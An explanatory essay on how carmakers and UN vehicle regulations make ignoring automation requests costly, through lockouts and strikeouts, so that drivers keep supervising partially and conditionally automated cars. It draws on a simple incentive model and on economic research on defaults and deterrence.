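# Making fallbacks costly to keep supervisors engaged with automation

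## Why a dependable fallback can make people stop answering

Many automated systems can stop safely by themselves but still need a person to watch them and answer their requests. The better the automatic stop, the less that person risks by not answering. Some manufacturers therefore penalize people who ignore the system by delaying them or temporarily locking them out of it. Most examples come from cars.

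Suppose that, half an hour into a two-hour motorway trip, the driver of a Tesla Model S picks up a phone and lets go of the wheel while Autosteer is keeping the car in its lane and at a set speed. According to *Autosteer*, a chapter of Tesla's owner's manual, a message tells the driver to apply slight force to the steering wheel. The touchscreen flashes, and eventually a chime sounds repeatedly. If the driver keeps ignoring the prompts, Autosteer switches off for the rest of the drive and a new message tells the driver to steer manually. If the driver still does nothing, the chime becomes continuous, the warning flashers come on and the car slows to a stop. If the driver takes the wheel while the car is slowing, nothing bad has happened, but the driver has to steer by hand for the remaining hour and a half.

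The driver here is a supervisor, a person whose job is to watch an automated system and answer its requests. Mütze (2024), in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, a briefing for the European Transport Safety Council, argues that "supervisor" already describes the user of such a car better than "driver" does. The message about the wheel is a request. The automatic slowing and stopping is the fallback, which is whatever the system does by itself when a request goes unanswered. The hour and a half of manual steering is an added cost, an inconvenience that the designers deliberately attached to not answering. It goes beyond what safety alone requires, because Tesla keeps the feature off even though the immediate danger ended when the driver took the wheel.

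### Partial and conditional automation

How much a fallback weakens a person's reason to answer depends on what their job was. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that usually supplies the vocabulary, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Levels 2 and 3, a machine controls both steering and speed for long stretches, but a person must still be ready to step in.

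Level 2 is partial automation. The car steers and keeps its speed while the driver watches the road throughout, looks out for whatever the system misses and takes over at once when necessary, without waiting for a request. Autosteer works this way. A driver who stops watching does not thereby become a passenger: under the SAE standard, someone who neglects the role of driver still has it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) takes the same line on responsibility, which stays with the driver however much the system does. (UNECE is the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, whose forum in Geneva writes most of the technical rules for vehicles in the European Union.)

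In Level 3, or conditional automation, the car does all the driving in set conditions, such as a traffic jam on a motorway. The person in the driver's seat may look away but must take over when the system issues a request. SAE International compares this to noticing a phone ring without having been watching it. The user has to be receptive to a request but doesn't have to monitor the road. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep their lane by themselves at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, calls the request a transition demand. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, says in *ALKS* that ultimate responsibility moves from the driver with assistance systems to the manufacturer with fully automated driving.

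The two fallbacks can look identical from outside, since the car slows down and stops in both, but they respond to different situations. In a partially automated car, the warnings concern the driver, who should have been watching and apparently was not. By the time the car performs its driver unavailability response, the automatic reaction to a driver who has ignored every warning, the lapse began some time ago. A transition demand usually concerns the road or the machine, such as an approaching motorway exit, the start of roadworks or the loss of lane markings. Until that moment the driver was free to look elsewhere, so the only possible lapse is a failure to respond from then on. If the driver doesn't respond, the car carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, its automatic stop.

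Regulation 157 prescribes the same manoeuvre for a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, so a design that penalised the driver for every such stop would sometimes penalise them for a fault in the car.

The word "fallback" causes confusion because the SAE standard makes it the user's job at Level 3. The user performs it by taking over, and an automatic stop in the lane only limits the damage if the user fails to act. SAE International treats a car's ability to always perform the fallback itself as the primary difference between Level 3 and Level 4, where the occupant is a passenger and need not respond to anything. So as the automatic stop in a Level 3 car becomes more dependable, the occupant's experience gets closer to a Level 4 ride, but the occupant must still answer requests to take over.

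### Risk compensation

People worried that safeguards invite carelessness long before automated driving existed. Researchers use the term "risk compensation" for taking less care because a safeguard has made carelessness less dangerous. In a 2000 lecture on injury prevention, James Hedlund described it as the idea that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) trace the hypothesis to Lave and Weber in 1970 and its first rigorous application to the economist Sam Peltzman in 1975. Peltzman studied the first American car safety regulations, which required cars to have seat belts. A belt makes a crash less harmful to the driver, so Peltzman argued that it also gives the driver less reason to avoid reckless driving. In the Chicago Booth Review interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalled finding more accidents, each less harmful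 on average, and no net change in driver deaths.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde later proposed a stronger theory, risk homeostasis, in which people keep to a target level of risk much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) gives the example that if a ladder is made twice as stable, people will climb twice as high. According to the theory, a safety device changes the accident rate only temporarily unless the amount of risk people are willing to accept also changes.

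The main dispute is over how much drivers compensate for safety devices. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, found Peltzman's conclusions unwarranted and the safety standards effective. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation but judged that the direct benefit of the devices far outweighed it. Peltzman now calls his 1975 paper "a primitive piece of work" and says that critics accept the basic theory and argue about magnitude. The amount of compensation may also vary from person to person. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, a study of one year of Israeli police records, linked safety systems to speeding tickets, but after it accounted for parking tickets, the link held only among cars that also had parking tickets.

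So risk compensation is real in some settings and usually incomplete, which is a weaker claim than Wilde's. Regulators nevertheless expect something like it in automated cars. Regulation 171 warns that the better the system, the more likely drivers are to trust it and to supervise it less over time. Mütze argues that if drivers stay alert because the system keeps making mistakes, then safe use requires a bad system, and no regulator could order a car to fail at regular intervals to keep its driver alert. Attaching a drawback to the fallback might avoid this problem, because engineers could make the driving as good as possible while the driver would still have something to lose by not answering.

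These warnings, however, are about trusting the car to drive. It is plausible that drivers also come to trust it to stop, but that needs its own evidence. A person who never expects the system to fail may ignore the road without thinking about the fallback at all. The fallback also has disadvantages already, since stopping on a motorway delays the driver and may put the car in danger from the traffic behind. Adding another disadvantage can help only where the existing ones are too small, too rare or too remote in the driver's mind to make them answer.

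### Informing, protecting and penalising

An alert signals that the driver needs to do something, and it ends when the driver does it. According to Tesla's *Autosteer* chapter for older Model S cars, the message about the steering wheel disappears once the car detects the driver's hands, and Autosteer continues as before. An alert can be loud and irritating without being a penalty, as long as the noise is meant to get the driver's attention.

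A safety stop is meant to protect people, and the simplest way to recognise one is to imagine that the driver has lost consciousness. Stopping the car would still protect the driver and everyone nearby, even though the prospect of a stop could not have changed what the driver did. European rules already provide for this case with a "risk mitigation function", which steers the car to a safe stop when the driver becomes unresponsive, for instance through illness. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) requires both alerts and an automatic stop for a good rating of partial automation.

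A penalty is meant to make drivers answer, this time or next time, because they expect a consequence if they don't. There are four kinds of penalty.

The briefest penalty is an unpleasant interruption, such as a jolt of the brakes or an unwanted halt. It is also the hardest to classify, because a single touch of the brakes may wake a dozing driver, reduce the force of a crash and annoy everyone on board. Only the part that is rougher or longer than is needed for safety counts as an added penalty. Under Regulation 157, when a transition demand begins, the car must suspend any built-in display that the driver was using for something other than driving. This is a borderline case. Someone halfway through a film will feel it as a loss, but it happens before the driver has had a chance to respond, so it belongs with the alerts.

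The next consequence is immediate loss of the assistance. If nothing else happens, the driver can switch it back on a moment later, so they only have to steer for a few seconds and press a button. Switching off also creates a hazard, because it leaves the steering to someone who may not be looking. Tesla therefore follows it with an automatic stop if the driver does not take the wheel.

Lockout, the loss of the function for a set period, increases the penalty for not answering. In the Model S it lasts for the rest of the drive, and according to the manual for the older cars, Autosteer becomes available again once the driver has stopped and shifted into Park. The penalty is therefore almost nothing two streets from home but considerable early in a long journey, unless there is a convenient place to pull in and park.

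The last kind is a record with later consequences. Tesla counts each lockout as a "strikeout", and five of them bring a week's suspension from Autosteer and from the company's more advanced driving assistance, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In the manual for older cars, the limit is three. In both versions, a strikeout expires after three and a half days without another. The record itself carries no immediate penalty, so it can influence only drivers who know about it. The touchscreen shows how many strikeouts remain. Taking over voluntarily never counts against the driver.

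During a Tesla suspension, the driver loses a convenience but keeps all the car's active safety features and the cruise control that adjusts to traffic. IIHS finds no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer, so suspending it forfeits no known safety benefit. A suspension can reduce risk even if it deters no one, because it keeps the feature away for a week from someone who has repeatedly misused it. Misuse would therefore drop during suspensions even if no driver had become more attentive. Researchers would get better evidence from how drivers behave once they have the feature back, or while they still have it and could lose it.

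### Attention and what the sensor measures

A car can penalize a driver only for something it detects, and it cannot detect attention. The older Model S checks for slight resistance or movement at the steering wheel, and using a turn signal, button or scroll wheel also counts as having hands on the wheel. A driver can pass that test while reading or thinking about something else. Newer cars may add a cabin camera, but cameras and other sensors only partly solve the problem. Regulation 171 states that driver monitoring looks for physical signs of disengagement and cannot at present assess cognitive disengagement directly. It defines "driver disengagement" as the system's determination that the driver is currently unable to drive safely, so under the rule, disengagement depends on what the car detects.

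Critics of punishment in workplace safety have long raised a similar objection. The ILO Encyclopaedia lists increasing the disadvantages of risky behaviour among four ways to motivate people towards safety, but rates punishment poorly. Penalties cause resentment and sometimes sabotage, and they target specific acts, such as not wearing a piece of equipment, instead of safety itself. The equivalent in a car would be a driver who learns the smallest movement that keeps the chime quiet.

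The objection has limits. A driver looking at a phone cannot see the road, so a measure that brings their eyes back up achieves something even if their mind wanders. In conditional automation, the measurement is also closer to the purpose, because the request is to take over the driving and the car can detect whether the driver has done so, although a driver can take the wheel before understanding the traffic around them. Partial automation is harder, because the request is for hands or eyes while the purpose is vigilance. In any design that penalises silence, the penalty may produce attention or only the behaviour that the sensor measures.

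## How an added cost changes the supervisor's choice

A small model helps a designer decide how inconvenient to make a supervisor's silence. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration.

### A model with numbers

Suppose a supervisor receives many requests and answers a share *a* of them, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Each loss is the average number of minutes per request that the person affected would give up to avoid it.

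Paying attention costs the supervisor ½*ka*², where *k* stands for how tiring the job is. Because *a* is squared, each further improvement is harder than the last. A supervisor will catch some requests just by happening to look up, but catching every one takes constant vigilance. An unanswered request costs the supervisor *H*, the harm or delay that the fallback causes even without the added cost, plus *K*, the added cost itself. It also imposes a cost *S* on other people, such as drivers stuck behind a car that has stopped in its lane.

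The supervisor leaves a share 1 − *a* unanswered, so their own loss is

½*ka*² + (1 − *a*)(*H* + *K*)

Answering slightly more often raises the first term at a rate of *ka* and lowers the second at a rate of *H* + *K*. The supervisor does best where the two rates are equal, at *ka* = *H* + *K*, which gives

*a* = (*H* + *K*) / *k*

If *H* + *K* is larger than *k*, the supervisor answers everything and *a* stays at 1.

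If *k* = 20, answering every request takes effort worth 10 minutes. With a crude fallback that costs the supervisor 10 minutes each time, *a* is 10/20, so they answer half the requests. If engineers improve the fallback until it costs only 1 minute, *a* falls to 1/20, and the supervisor answers one request in twenty. This is an example of risk compensation. An added cost of 9 minutes per fallback brings the share back to half, and an added cost of 19 minutes brings it to 1. The 9 minutes also cancel the supervisor's gain from the better fallback, since each unanswered request costs them 10 minutes again.

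*S* appears nowhere in the formula for *a*, because the supervisor does not bear the harm to others. That is the main reason to consider an added cost at all. To see whether it is worthwhile, add *S* to the loss from each unanswered request. The total for everyone is ½*ka*² + (1 − *a*)(*H* + *K* + *S*). Since *H* + *K* equals *ka*, this simplifies to

*S* + (*k* − *S*)*a* − (*k*/2)*a*²

| Added cost *K* | Share answered *a* | Total loss if *S* = 3 | Total loss if *S* = 10 | Total loss if *S* = 30 |
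|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 3.8 | 10.5 | 29.5 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 9 | 12.5 | 22.5 |
| 19 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When an unanswered request does little harm to others (*S* = 3), both penalties make the outcome worse. Answering every request takes 10 minutes of effort, while ignoring nearly all of them leads to a total loss of less than 4 minutes. Ignoring such requests is sensible, and the designer would do better to send fewer of them. When the harm is large (*S* = 30), the full penalty cuts the total loss by two thirds. The full penalty and no penalty produce the same total loss at *S* = 9.5.

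The middle column is less intuitive. With *S* = 10, a penalty of 9 is worse than either no penalty or one of 19, even though it gets ten times as many answers as no penalty. Half the requests still go unanswered, so others lose 5 minutes on average. The supervisor spends 2.5 minutes on attention and loses 0.5 to the fallback and 4.5 to the penalty. A penalty of 19 is never incurred, because every request gets answered. In this model, the total is always lowest with either no penalty or one large enough to get every request answered.

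That result depends on the penalty being pure waste. *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (Shavell, 2003) relies heavily on the distinction between fines and other sanctions. A fine transfers money, so society loses nothing apart from the expense of collection. Prison is a loss to society, because the prisoner suffers and nobody receives what they lose. A lockout is more like prison, because nobody receives the minutes a driver spends waiting on the hard shoulder, though it may offset some of this loss if it keeps a careless driver away from the feature. If the 9 minutes in the model were a fine, the total at *S* = 10 would fall from 12.5 to 8, and the middling penalty would be the best of the three.

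### Related models of people checking AI

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a similar choice, in which a person can accept an AI's advice or work out an answer alone. A correct result brings a reward γ, a wrong one brings a penalty β, and thinking costs λ. A rational person accepts the advice whenever the AI's chance of being right exceeds their own chance minus λ/(γ + β). If the reward and the penalty are both 5 and thinking costs 1, they will defer to an AI up to ten percentage points less accurate than they are. To reduce this deference, the paper proposes a bonus for independent decisions. In the supervisor model above, a bonus of 9 for each answer would raise *a* exactly as much as a penalty of 9 for each silence, without giving anyone a reason to stop using the system. But someone would have to fund the bonus, and a carmaker can withdraw a feature far more easily than it can pay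 its customers to watch the road.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) addresses a problem that Bastani and Cachon identified in 2025: under some payment schemes, the cost of keeping people working hard grows rapidly as the AI becomes more accurate. The supervisor model is less demanding, since *K* has to rise only by as much as *H* falls. The difference probably comes from what the employer or the machine can observe. A car detects whether someone answered its request, but an employer who sees only finished work may not be able to tell careful checking from no checking when the AI is usually right.

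*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a more drastic solution, in which an employer who wants effort from a person becomes more likely to give that person the final decision and invests less in making the AI reliable. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) adds, in an account of the paper, that a better AI can hurt a firm if its staff try less as a result.

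### When the supervisor cannot answer, or has other options

The model assumes that the supervisor can always answer. A driver who is asleep or has had a stroke cannot answer, and incurs *K* however large it is. Shavell gives a comparable case. An act does harm of 100, the largest available sanction is 50, and some people gain 40 from the act while others gain 70. If the authorities can't tell the two groups apart, a sanction of 40 stops the first group and only hurts the second, while any smaller sanction hurts everyone and stops nobody. The best sanction is therefore either 40 or zero, depending on the sizes of the two groups.

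Applied to the supervisor, the same reasoning limits when the full penalty of 19 is better than no penalty. With *S* = 10, it is better only if fewer than about one request in forty reaches someone who cannot answer. With *S* = 30, it remains better until about half of requests do. Sleep is a mixed case because a driver who knows about the penalty may decide not to set out tired, whereas a driver who falls ill has no such earlier choice.

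Supervisors also differ in how hard they find the job. A supervisor with *k* = 40 answers only half the requests under the penalty of 19, and with *S* = 10 the penalty raises the total loss from about 10.7 to 20. A penalty just large enough for an average driver is therefore a middling one for a driver who struggles to concentrate.

Shavell (1987), in *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, argues that if courts knew everything, they would threaten costly sanctions only where the threat would work, and would never have to carry them out. Real courts make mistakes, so they do punish people. A car that detects only that a hand is off the wheel has much less information than a court.

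False alarms are unfair, and they also weaken the incentive to answer. Suppose the sensor misses one in five genuine answers, and each miss triggers the fallback and the penalty. Answering then saves the supervisor, on average, only four fifths of *H* + *K*. With *K* = 9, the share of requests answered drops from 0.5 to 0.4. Raising the penalty to 11.5 would restore it, but supervisors whose answers the sensor missed would also face the higher penalty. Unnecessary requests do a different kind of damage by using up attention where *S* is close to zero.

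Supervisors can also stop using the system. In the model, the supervisor's own loss per request is about 1 minute with no added cost, 7.5 minutes with *K* = 9 and 10 minutes with *K* = 19. Someone who values the automation at 5 minutes per request will use it in the first case and give it up in the other two. In Shavell's legal example of the same danger, a lost hiker finds an empty cabin but does not break in to phone for help because he fears punishment. A driver who gives up partial automation loses mainly comfort, as does a driver whose access Tesla suspends, but quitting causes harm if the machine drives better than the person.

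If a company introduces a penalty and some people quit using the feature, those who stay are likely to be the ones who find it easy to stay attentive or who value the feature highly. Average attentiveness among users could therefore rise even if no individual became more attentive.

The model treats an answer as either given or not, but real warnings escalate over time. A supervisor who learns how long the warnings last can ignore the early ones and respond only to the final chime. Noticing a loud chime takes little effort, and if *k* is 5 for that task, a penalty of 9 gets the driver to answer every final chime but keep their eyes off the road until it sounds. The designer can reduce this by penalising late answers too, but this also penalises more people who were merely slow.

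### Penalty defaults in contract law

Lawyers developed the idea of a deliberately unattractive default long before carmakers needed one. When a contract leaves something out, courts fill the gap with a default rule, usually one that supplies what the parties would probably have agreed to. *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), by Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, drew attention to "penalty defaults", which instead give at least one party a term it would not want, so that the party has a reason to speak up and write its own.

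One of Ayres and Gertner's examples comes from American sales law. If a contract omits the price, a court can supply a reasonable one, but if it omits the quantity, the court will generally not enforce it. The default quantity is effectively zero, which neither side wants, and stating a number takes almost no effort. Another example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854 in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken shaft late and the mill stood idle. The court refused the owners their lost profits because the carrier had no reason to foresee them. In Ayres and Gertner's reading, the rule encourages a customer with an unusually large amount at stake to tell the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more.

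In the model's terms, contracting parties face a low *k* and a high *K*, so hardly anyone should stay silent. The comparison with driving is weaker in two respects. First, the mill owner already knows what the shaft is worth and only has to mention it, while a driver may need to find out what is happening on the road, within a few seconds, before answering a request. Second, the carrier in *Hadley* keeps the money that the mill owner does not recover, so a badly chosen rule wastes less than a badly chosen lockout.

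### Forcing people to decide

The closest economic parallel concerns American workplace pensions. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), Carroll, Choi and colleagues studied enrolment in a large financial company's retirement savings plan. Until November 1997, the company required new employees to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join. It then switched to a telephone system, and employees who did nothing were not enrolled. Three months after hiring, enrolment was 28 percentage points higher among employees who had been required to return the form than among those hired under the telephone system.

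Their theoretical model explains when such a requirement helps. Each employee has an ideal savings rate and loses more the further the default is from it. Changing the rate takes effort, which varies from day to day, so it can make sense to wait for a convenient moment. People who put too much weight on the present wait too long. A default close to the ideal does them little harm, and a terrible one gets them to act at once. Defaults in the "hump" between these are bad enough to hurt but not bad enough to end the procrastination. A default far outside the range anyone would choose is mathematically equivalent to forcing a decision.

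The hump resembles the middling penalty in the supervisor model, but the reasons differ. Carroll and colleagues' employees harm themselves by delaying, so a worse default can leave them better off. If they did not procrastinate, the hump would vanish and a worse default could never help them. The supervisor does not procrastinate, and every increase in *K* up to 19 makes them worse off, so only other people can gain from the increase.

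The pension company imposed no tangible penalty for failing to return the form, yet only 5% of employees failed to return it. Carroll and colleagues attribute this to the form's place in a packet of legally required paperwork and to reminders from the personnel department. The natural experiment therefore supports asking people for an explicit answer, but provides little evidence about penalizing those who don't give one.

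Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Active Choice, Implicit Defaults, and the Incentive to Choose*, followed employees of a large American retailer who took long-term medicines. When employees had to sign up for home delivery, 6% of eligible prescriptions used it. The company's insurance plan then told employees to choose between home delivery and collection from a pharmacy. It would subsidise two more collections, but not a third until they had chosen. After this change, 42% chose delivery, 39% chose the pharmacy, and 19% made no choice and lost the subsidy.

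The employees with the smallest subsidies were the most likely not to choose, as expected from *a* = (*H* + *K*)/*k*. Even so, nearly a fifth did not respond, which is a lot given that a telephone call would have restored the subsidy and the insurer had sent letters and made automated calls. Beshears and colleagues note that making the default less attractive encourages people to choose but leaves those who still do not choose worse off. The study included only one penalty, so it cannot show how many more would have responded to a harsher one.

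In both cases, people make the decision rarely and can think about it for days, and the employer wants only the decision. A supervisor has to respond repeatedly, and each response is useful only if the supervisor is paying attention. Carroll and colleagues also recommend a good default over a forced decision when the person choosing knows less than the planner, as with the selection of investment funds. Similarly, a driver who has just looked up from a phone may have less information about the surrounding traffic than the car does.

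### Certainty, speed and severity

In the model, a penalty of 18 that follows half of all silences has the same effect as a penalty of 9 that follows every one. Research on crime suggests that people do not treat the two alike. In *Deterrence*, Nagin reviews the evidence and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Standard theory would predict otherwise for people who dislike risk. Shavell calculates that they should fear a 20% chance of losing $1,000 more than a 40% chance of losing $500.

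Harsher penalties deter somewhat more, but with diminishing returns. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two qualifying convictions faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. Their arrest rates were about 20% lower than those of similar people with one qualifying conviction, and the researchers judged that the cost of the long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. Studies of harsher sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, and of the move to adult courts at 18 in Florida found no clear deterrent effect. But a randomised trial found that the imminent threat of even a short time in jail made people much more likely to pay overdue fines. Nagin concludes that a penalty can be modest but must be unpleasant enough to matter. For a car, that favours a short lockout that reliably follows an ignored warning over a long one that rarely does, and sensors make this reliability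 easier to achieve than it is for police.

The evidence that swift punishment deters more is weaker than most people assume. In *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, Dušek and Traxler (2024) studied speed cameras in Říčany, a town near Prague. Administrative backlogs delayed some tickets by up to three months, and the researchers later randomised the order in which officials processed others. Receiving a ticket cut a driver's likelihood of speeding by 34 to 44%, and the effect lasted, but it was no larger for swift tickets than for late ones. Crime researchers they surveyed had expected swift tickets to deter more. Delay did reduce the share of drivers who paid on time by 7 to 9%, perhaps because drivers who got a late ticket inferred that the town would be slow to enforce payment. In a laboratory experiment, Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues found that sanctions deterred most when they came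 either immediately or after the longest delay.

People also have to know about the penalty. Dusek, Pardo and Traxler (2020), in *Salience, Incentives, and Timely Compliance*, randomly varied the wording of 80,000 speeding tickets. Emphasising the penalty for late payment led more people to pay, while emphasising only the deadline did not. Showing a Tesla driver the number of remaining strikeouts on the touchscreen also emphasises the penalty. A chime is closer to the deadline-only message if the driver doesn't know what follows it.

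These findings apply only partly to supervision. Nagin suggests that certainty matters partly because an arrest brings shame and the disapproval of friends and family, but a driver who loses Autosteer on an empty motorway faces neither. The delays in the Czech study lasted weeks, so they are weak evidence of how a penalty after ten seconds would differ from one after a minute. The larger difference is that a driver who decides not to speed can carry out that decision, while a supervisor who decides to stay alert can still lose attention an hour later. A threat can strengthen the supervisor's decision without necessarily preventing the lapse.

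## What vehicle rules and safety ratings require

UN rules sometimes require a car to lock its driver out of the automation after the car has had to stop, or begin to stop, by itself. An American safety rating gives credit for a similar lockout. These lockouts last no longer than the drive, so they are milder than Tesla's week-long suspensions. They differ in how much a driver can ignore before being locked out, and in whether the driver must have done something wrong.

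### The automatic stop in conditional automation

UNECE's Regulation 157 covers systems that drive a car on a motorway while the driver does something else, such as watching a film on the built-in screen. Its "01 series" version, which took effect in January 2023, raised the top speed for these systems from 60 to 130 km/h. A system that goes faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during an automatic stop, so that it can reach a hard shoulder if there is one.

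The timing of a transition demand depends on its cause. For a planned event, such as reaching the driver's exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or bad weather, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. A fault that affects the system requires an immediate demand.

The car also requests a takeover if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt. It continually checks for signs that the driver could take over, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it cannot confirm at least two such signs within 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. The driver may therefore watch a film, but a driver who falls asleep will soon get a request to take over.

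A transition demand starts with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, while the car keeps driving. Within 4 seconds the car must escalate the demand and add a warning that the driver can feel, and it must keep this up until the demand ends. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand started before beginning the minimal risk manoeuvre, but it may begin at once if the system or the vehicle has a severe fault. Regulation 157 sets no maximum wait, although the car must leave enough time to stop before it reaches a planned event.

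The driver can take over by holding the wheel and steering, braking or accelerating firmly enough to override the system. Holding the wheel alone also counts, but only if the car can confirm that the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors, or has turned their head towards the driving task.

If the driver doesn't respond, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows down, aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 120 km/h needs about 8 seconds and 140 metres to stop. This is firm braking, but Regulation 157 classes braking as an emergency manoeuvre only above 5 m/s². The car may also brake harder very briefly as a warning to get the driver's attention. It must stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances, which may be on the hard shoulder or in its own lane.

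Once the car is stationary, the system switches itself off (paragraph 5.5.4). The hazard lights stay on until someone turns them off, and the car moves away only when the driver makes it. Under paragraph 5.5.5, the driver cannot reactivate the system after any minimal risk manoeuvre until a new engine start or run cycle (the time between switching the vehicle on and switching it off).

### The restart rule

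The compulsory restart in paragraph 5.5.5 may be an engineering precaution rather than a penalty for not answering, though Regulation 157 gives no reason for it. The rule applies to every minimal risk manoeuvre, including one triggered by a fault while the driver was alert and ready to take over. It also appears among the rules on fail-safe behaviour. The system has to check itself for failures, and UNECE gives the example of a system that, after the vehicle starts, has to detect at least one object as far away as its sensors are supposed to reach. The restart might therefore be meant to check that the system works after a minimal risk manoeuvre.

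Whatever its purpose, the rule inconveniences the driver, and it can inconvenience a driver who responds more than one who never does. Someone designing a penalty from scratch would probably not choose this pattern. A driver who ignores everything until the car is standing on the hard shoulder can switch the car off and on, rejoin the traffic and, if nothing is broken, soon have the system back. A driver who wakes up after 12 seconds and takes the wheel while the car is braking also ends the manoeuvre. On a literal reading, this second driver loses the system too, but is in moving traffic and has to drive manually until there is somewhere to stop.

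The rule rewards a driver who responds before the braking starts, because no minimal risk manoeuvre has occurred and the system remains available. It covers only conditional automation. When the system switches off, the car must not automatically switch to another function that steers or controls speed, but paragraph 5.5.5 does not stop the driver from turning on partial automation if the car has it. The driver can then no longer watch a film but keeps much of the comfort of automated driving.

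Negotiators have since worked on how the system behaves when a new run cycle starts. In July 2024 the United Kingdom proposed clarifying when the system may come back automatically at that point, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), part of a website that tracks the UN forum's documents. In June 2025 the forum voted 37 to 0 to adopt new terminology for the system's status after a start. Both changes appear to concern a neighbouring rule, paragraph 6.2.2, which requires the system to be off at the start of each run cycle.

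That rule makes an exception for automatic restarts, such as when an engine shuts off at a standstill to save fuel and then starts again. The 2023 text of paragraph 5.5.5 had no such exception, so a carmaker could conceivably argue that an automatic restart ends the lockout, although the lockout would then achieve very little.

Some cars will be able to avoid paragraph 5.5.5. In June 2026 the forum adopted what UN News calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It takes effect on the date it specifies in every participating country that has not objected or declined to apply it, according to the United Nations' formal notice (2026).

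GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that the forum adopted 92 amendments at the same time to adapt older rules to automated driving. The proposed amendment to Regulation 157, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), exempts any lane-keeping system approved under the new regulation. A carmaker that takes this route no longer has to follow paragraph 5.5.5. The fallback provisions of Regulation 185 instead determine what its drivers can do after an automatic stop.

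### Looking away in partial automation

In partial automation, the driver's behaviour starts the countdown. Under the original 2024 text of UNECE's Regulation 171, when the driver of a car travelling faster than 10 km/h looks away, the car must react within the following times.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do | Distance covered at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road | 167 m |
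| 8 seconds | Strengthen the request, with sound or vibration | 267 m |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take direct control at once | 433 m |
| 18 seconds | Begin the driver unavailability response | 600 m |

The last two times come from separate limits, both counted from the escalated request. The direct control alert must follow within 5 seconds and the unavailability response within 10. Carmakers may act sooner, skip stages or combine them. The unavailability response is a safe stop. If the system can change lanes at its own suggestion, it must also be able to move to a slower or emergency lane on a motorway.

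A separate time limit applies when the driver's hands are off the wheel. The car must ask the driver to put them back after 5 seconds, or after 10 if it can confirm that the driver is still watching the road. It must escalate the request within another 10 seconds and begin the automatic stop within 10 more, so the stop must begin no later than 25 or 30 seconds after the hands leave the wheel.

These limits are much tighter than the earlier European ones. Mütze (2024) calculates in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* that under the older steering regulation a car could travel for a minute with nobody holding the wheel, covering two kilometres at 120 km/h. The system then simply switched itself off.

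A driver can stop the eyes-on countdown by looking at the road, the mirrors or another area relevant to driving, but not the dashboard. The look must last at least 200 milliseconds, or longer if the situation requires it. Drivers could otherwise keep using a phone indefinitely by glancing up briefly, so Regulation 171 also requires carmakers to address repeated brief glances. Carmakers might require a longer look at the road or repeat the request immediately.

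Under paragraph 5.5.4.2.8.1, if a driver shows prolonged insufficient engagement, the car must prevent the system from being activated for the rest of the run cycle, "at least when this leads to more than one" driver unavailability response. The first response therefore need not have any consequence for the driver beyond the stop itself. The second must trigger this lockout, though a carmaker may impose it earlier, as Tesla does. A response counts once it has begun, even if the driver takes the wheel as soon as the car starts to slow.

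This lockout is much more like a penalty than the one in Regulation 157, because the driver's conduct triggers it, not a technical fault. Like a Tesla suspension, it also protects people simply by denying the system to someone who has misused it.

The penalty has two weaknesses as a deterrent. The first is that few drivers are likely to reach it. A driver who checks messages but looks up at every chime gets only alerts. The penalty applies only to drivers who trigger two unavailability responses in one trip, ignoring the car for up to 18 seconds each time.

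The other weakness is that drivers may not know about the lockout. Regulation 171 requires carmakers to publish information about how the car detects disengagement and what its warnings mean, but the list of required topics has no separate item for the lockout. As with the Czech speeding tickets, people have little reason to act in time to avoid a penalty they don't know about.

### Objections and later amendments

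The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, wanted cars to alert distracted drivers sooner than Regulation 171 requires. The regulation allows five seconds before an alert in all situations. EU rules for distraction warnings already required an alert after 3.5 seconds at higher speeds, with an extra 1.5 seconds only in exceptional situations. Before countries voted on the text in January 2024, ETSC asked for a limit of 3.5 seconds, or preferably two. It cited a 2006 study of everyday driving, which found that looking away for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The countries kept the five-second limit, but the drafters accepted ETSC's proposal to exclude the dashboard from the areas that count as watching the road.

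If the danger rises after two seconds, as he argues, most risky glances end long before any penalty could follow. A lockout can therefore reduce them only indirectly, by making drivers more careful in general.

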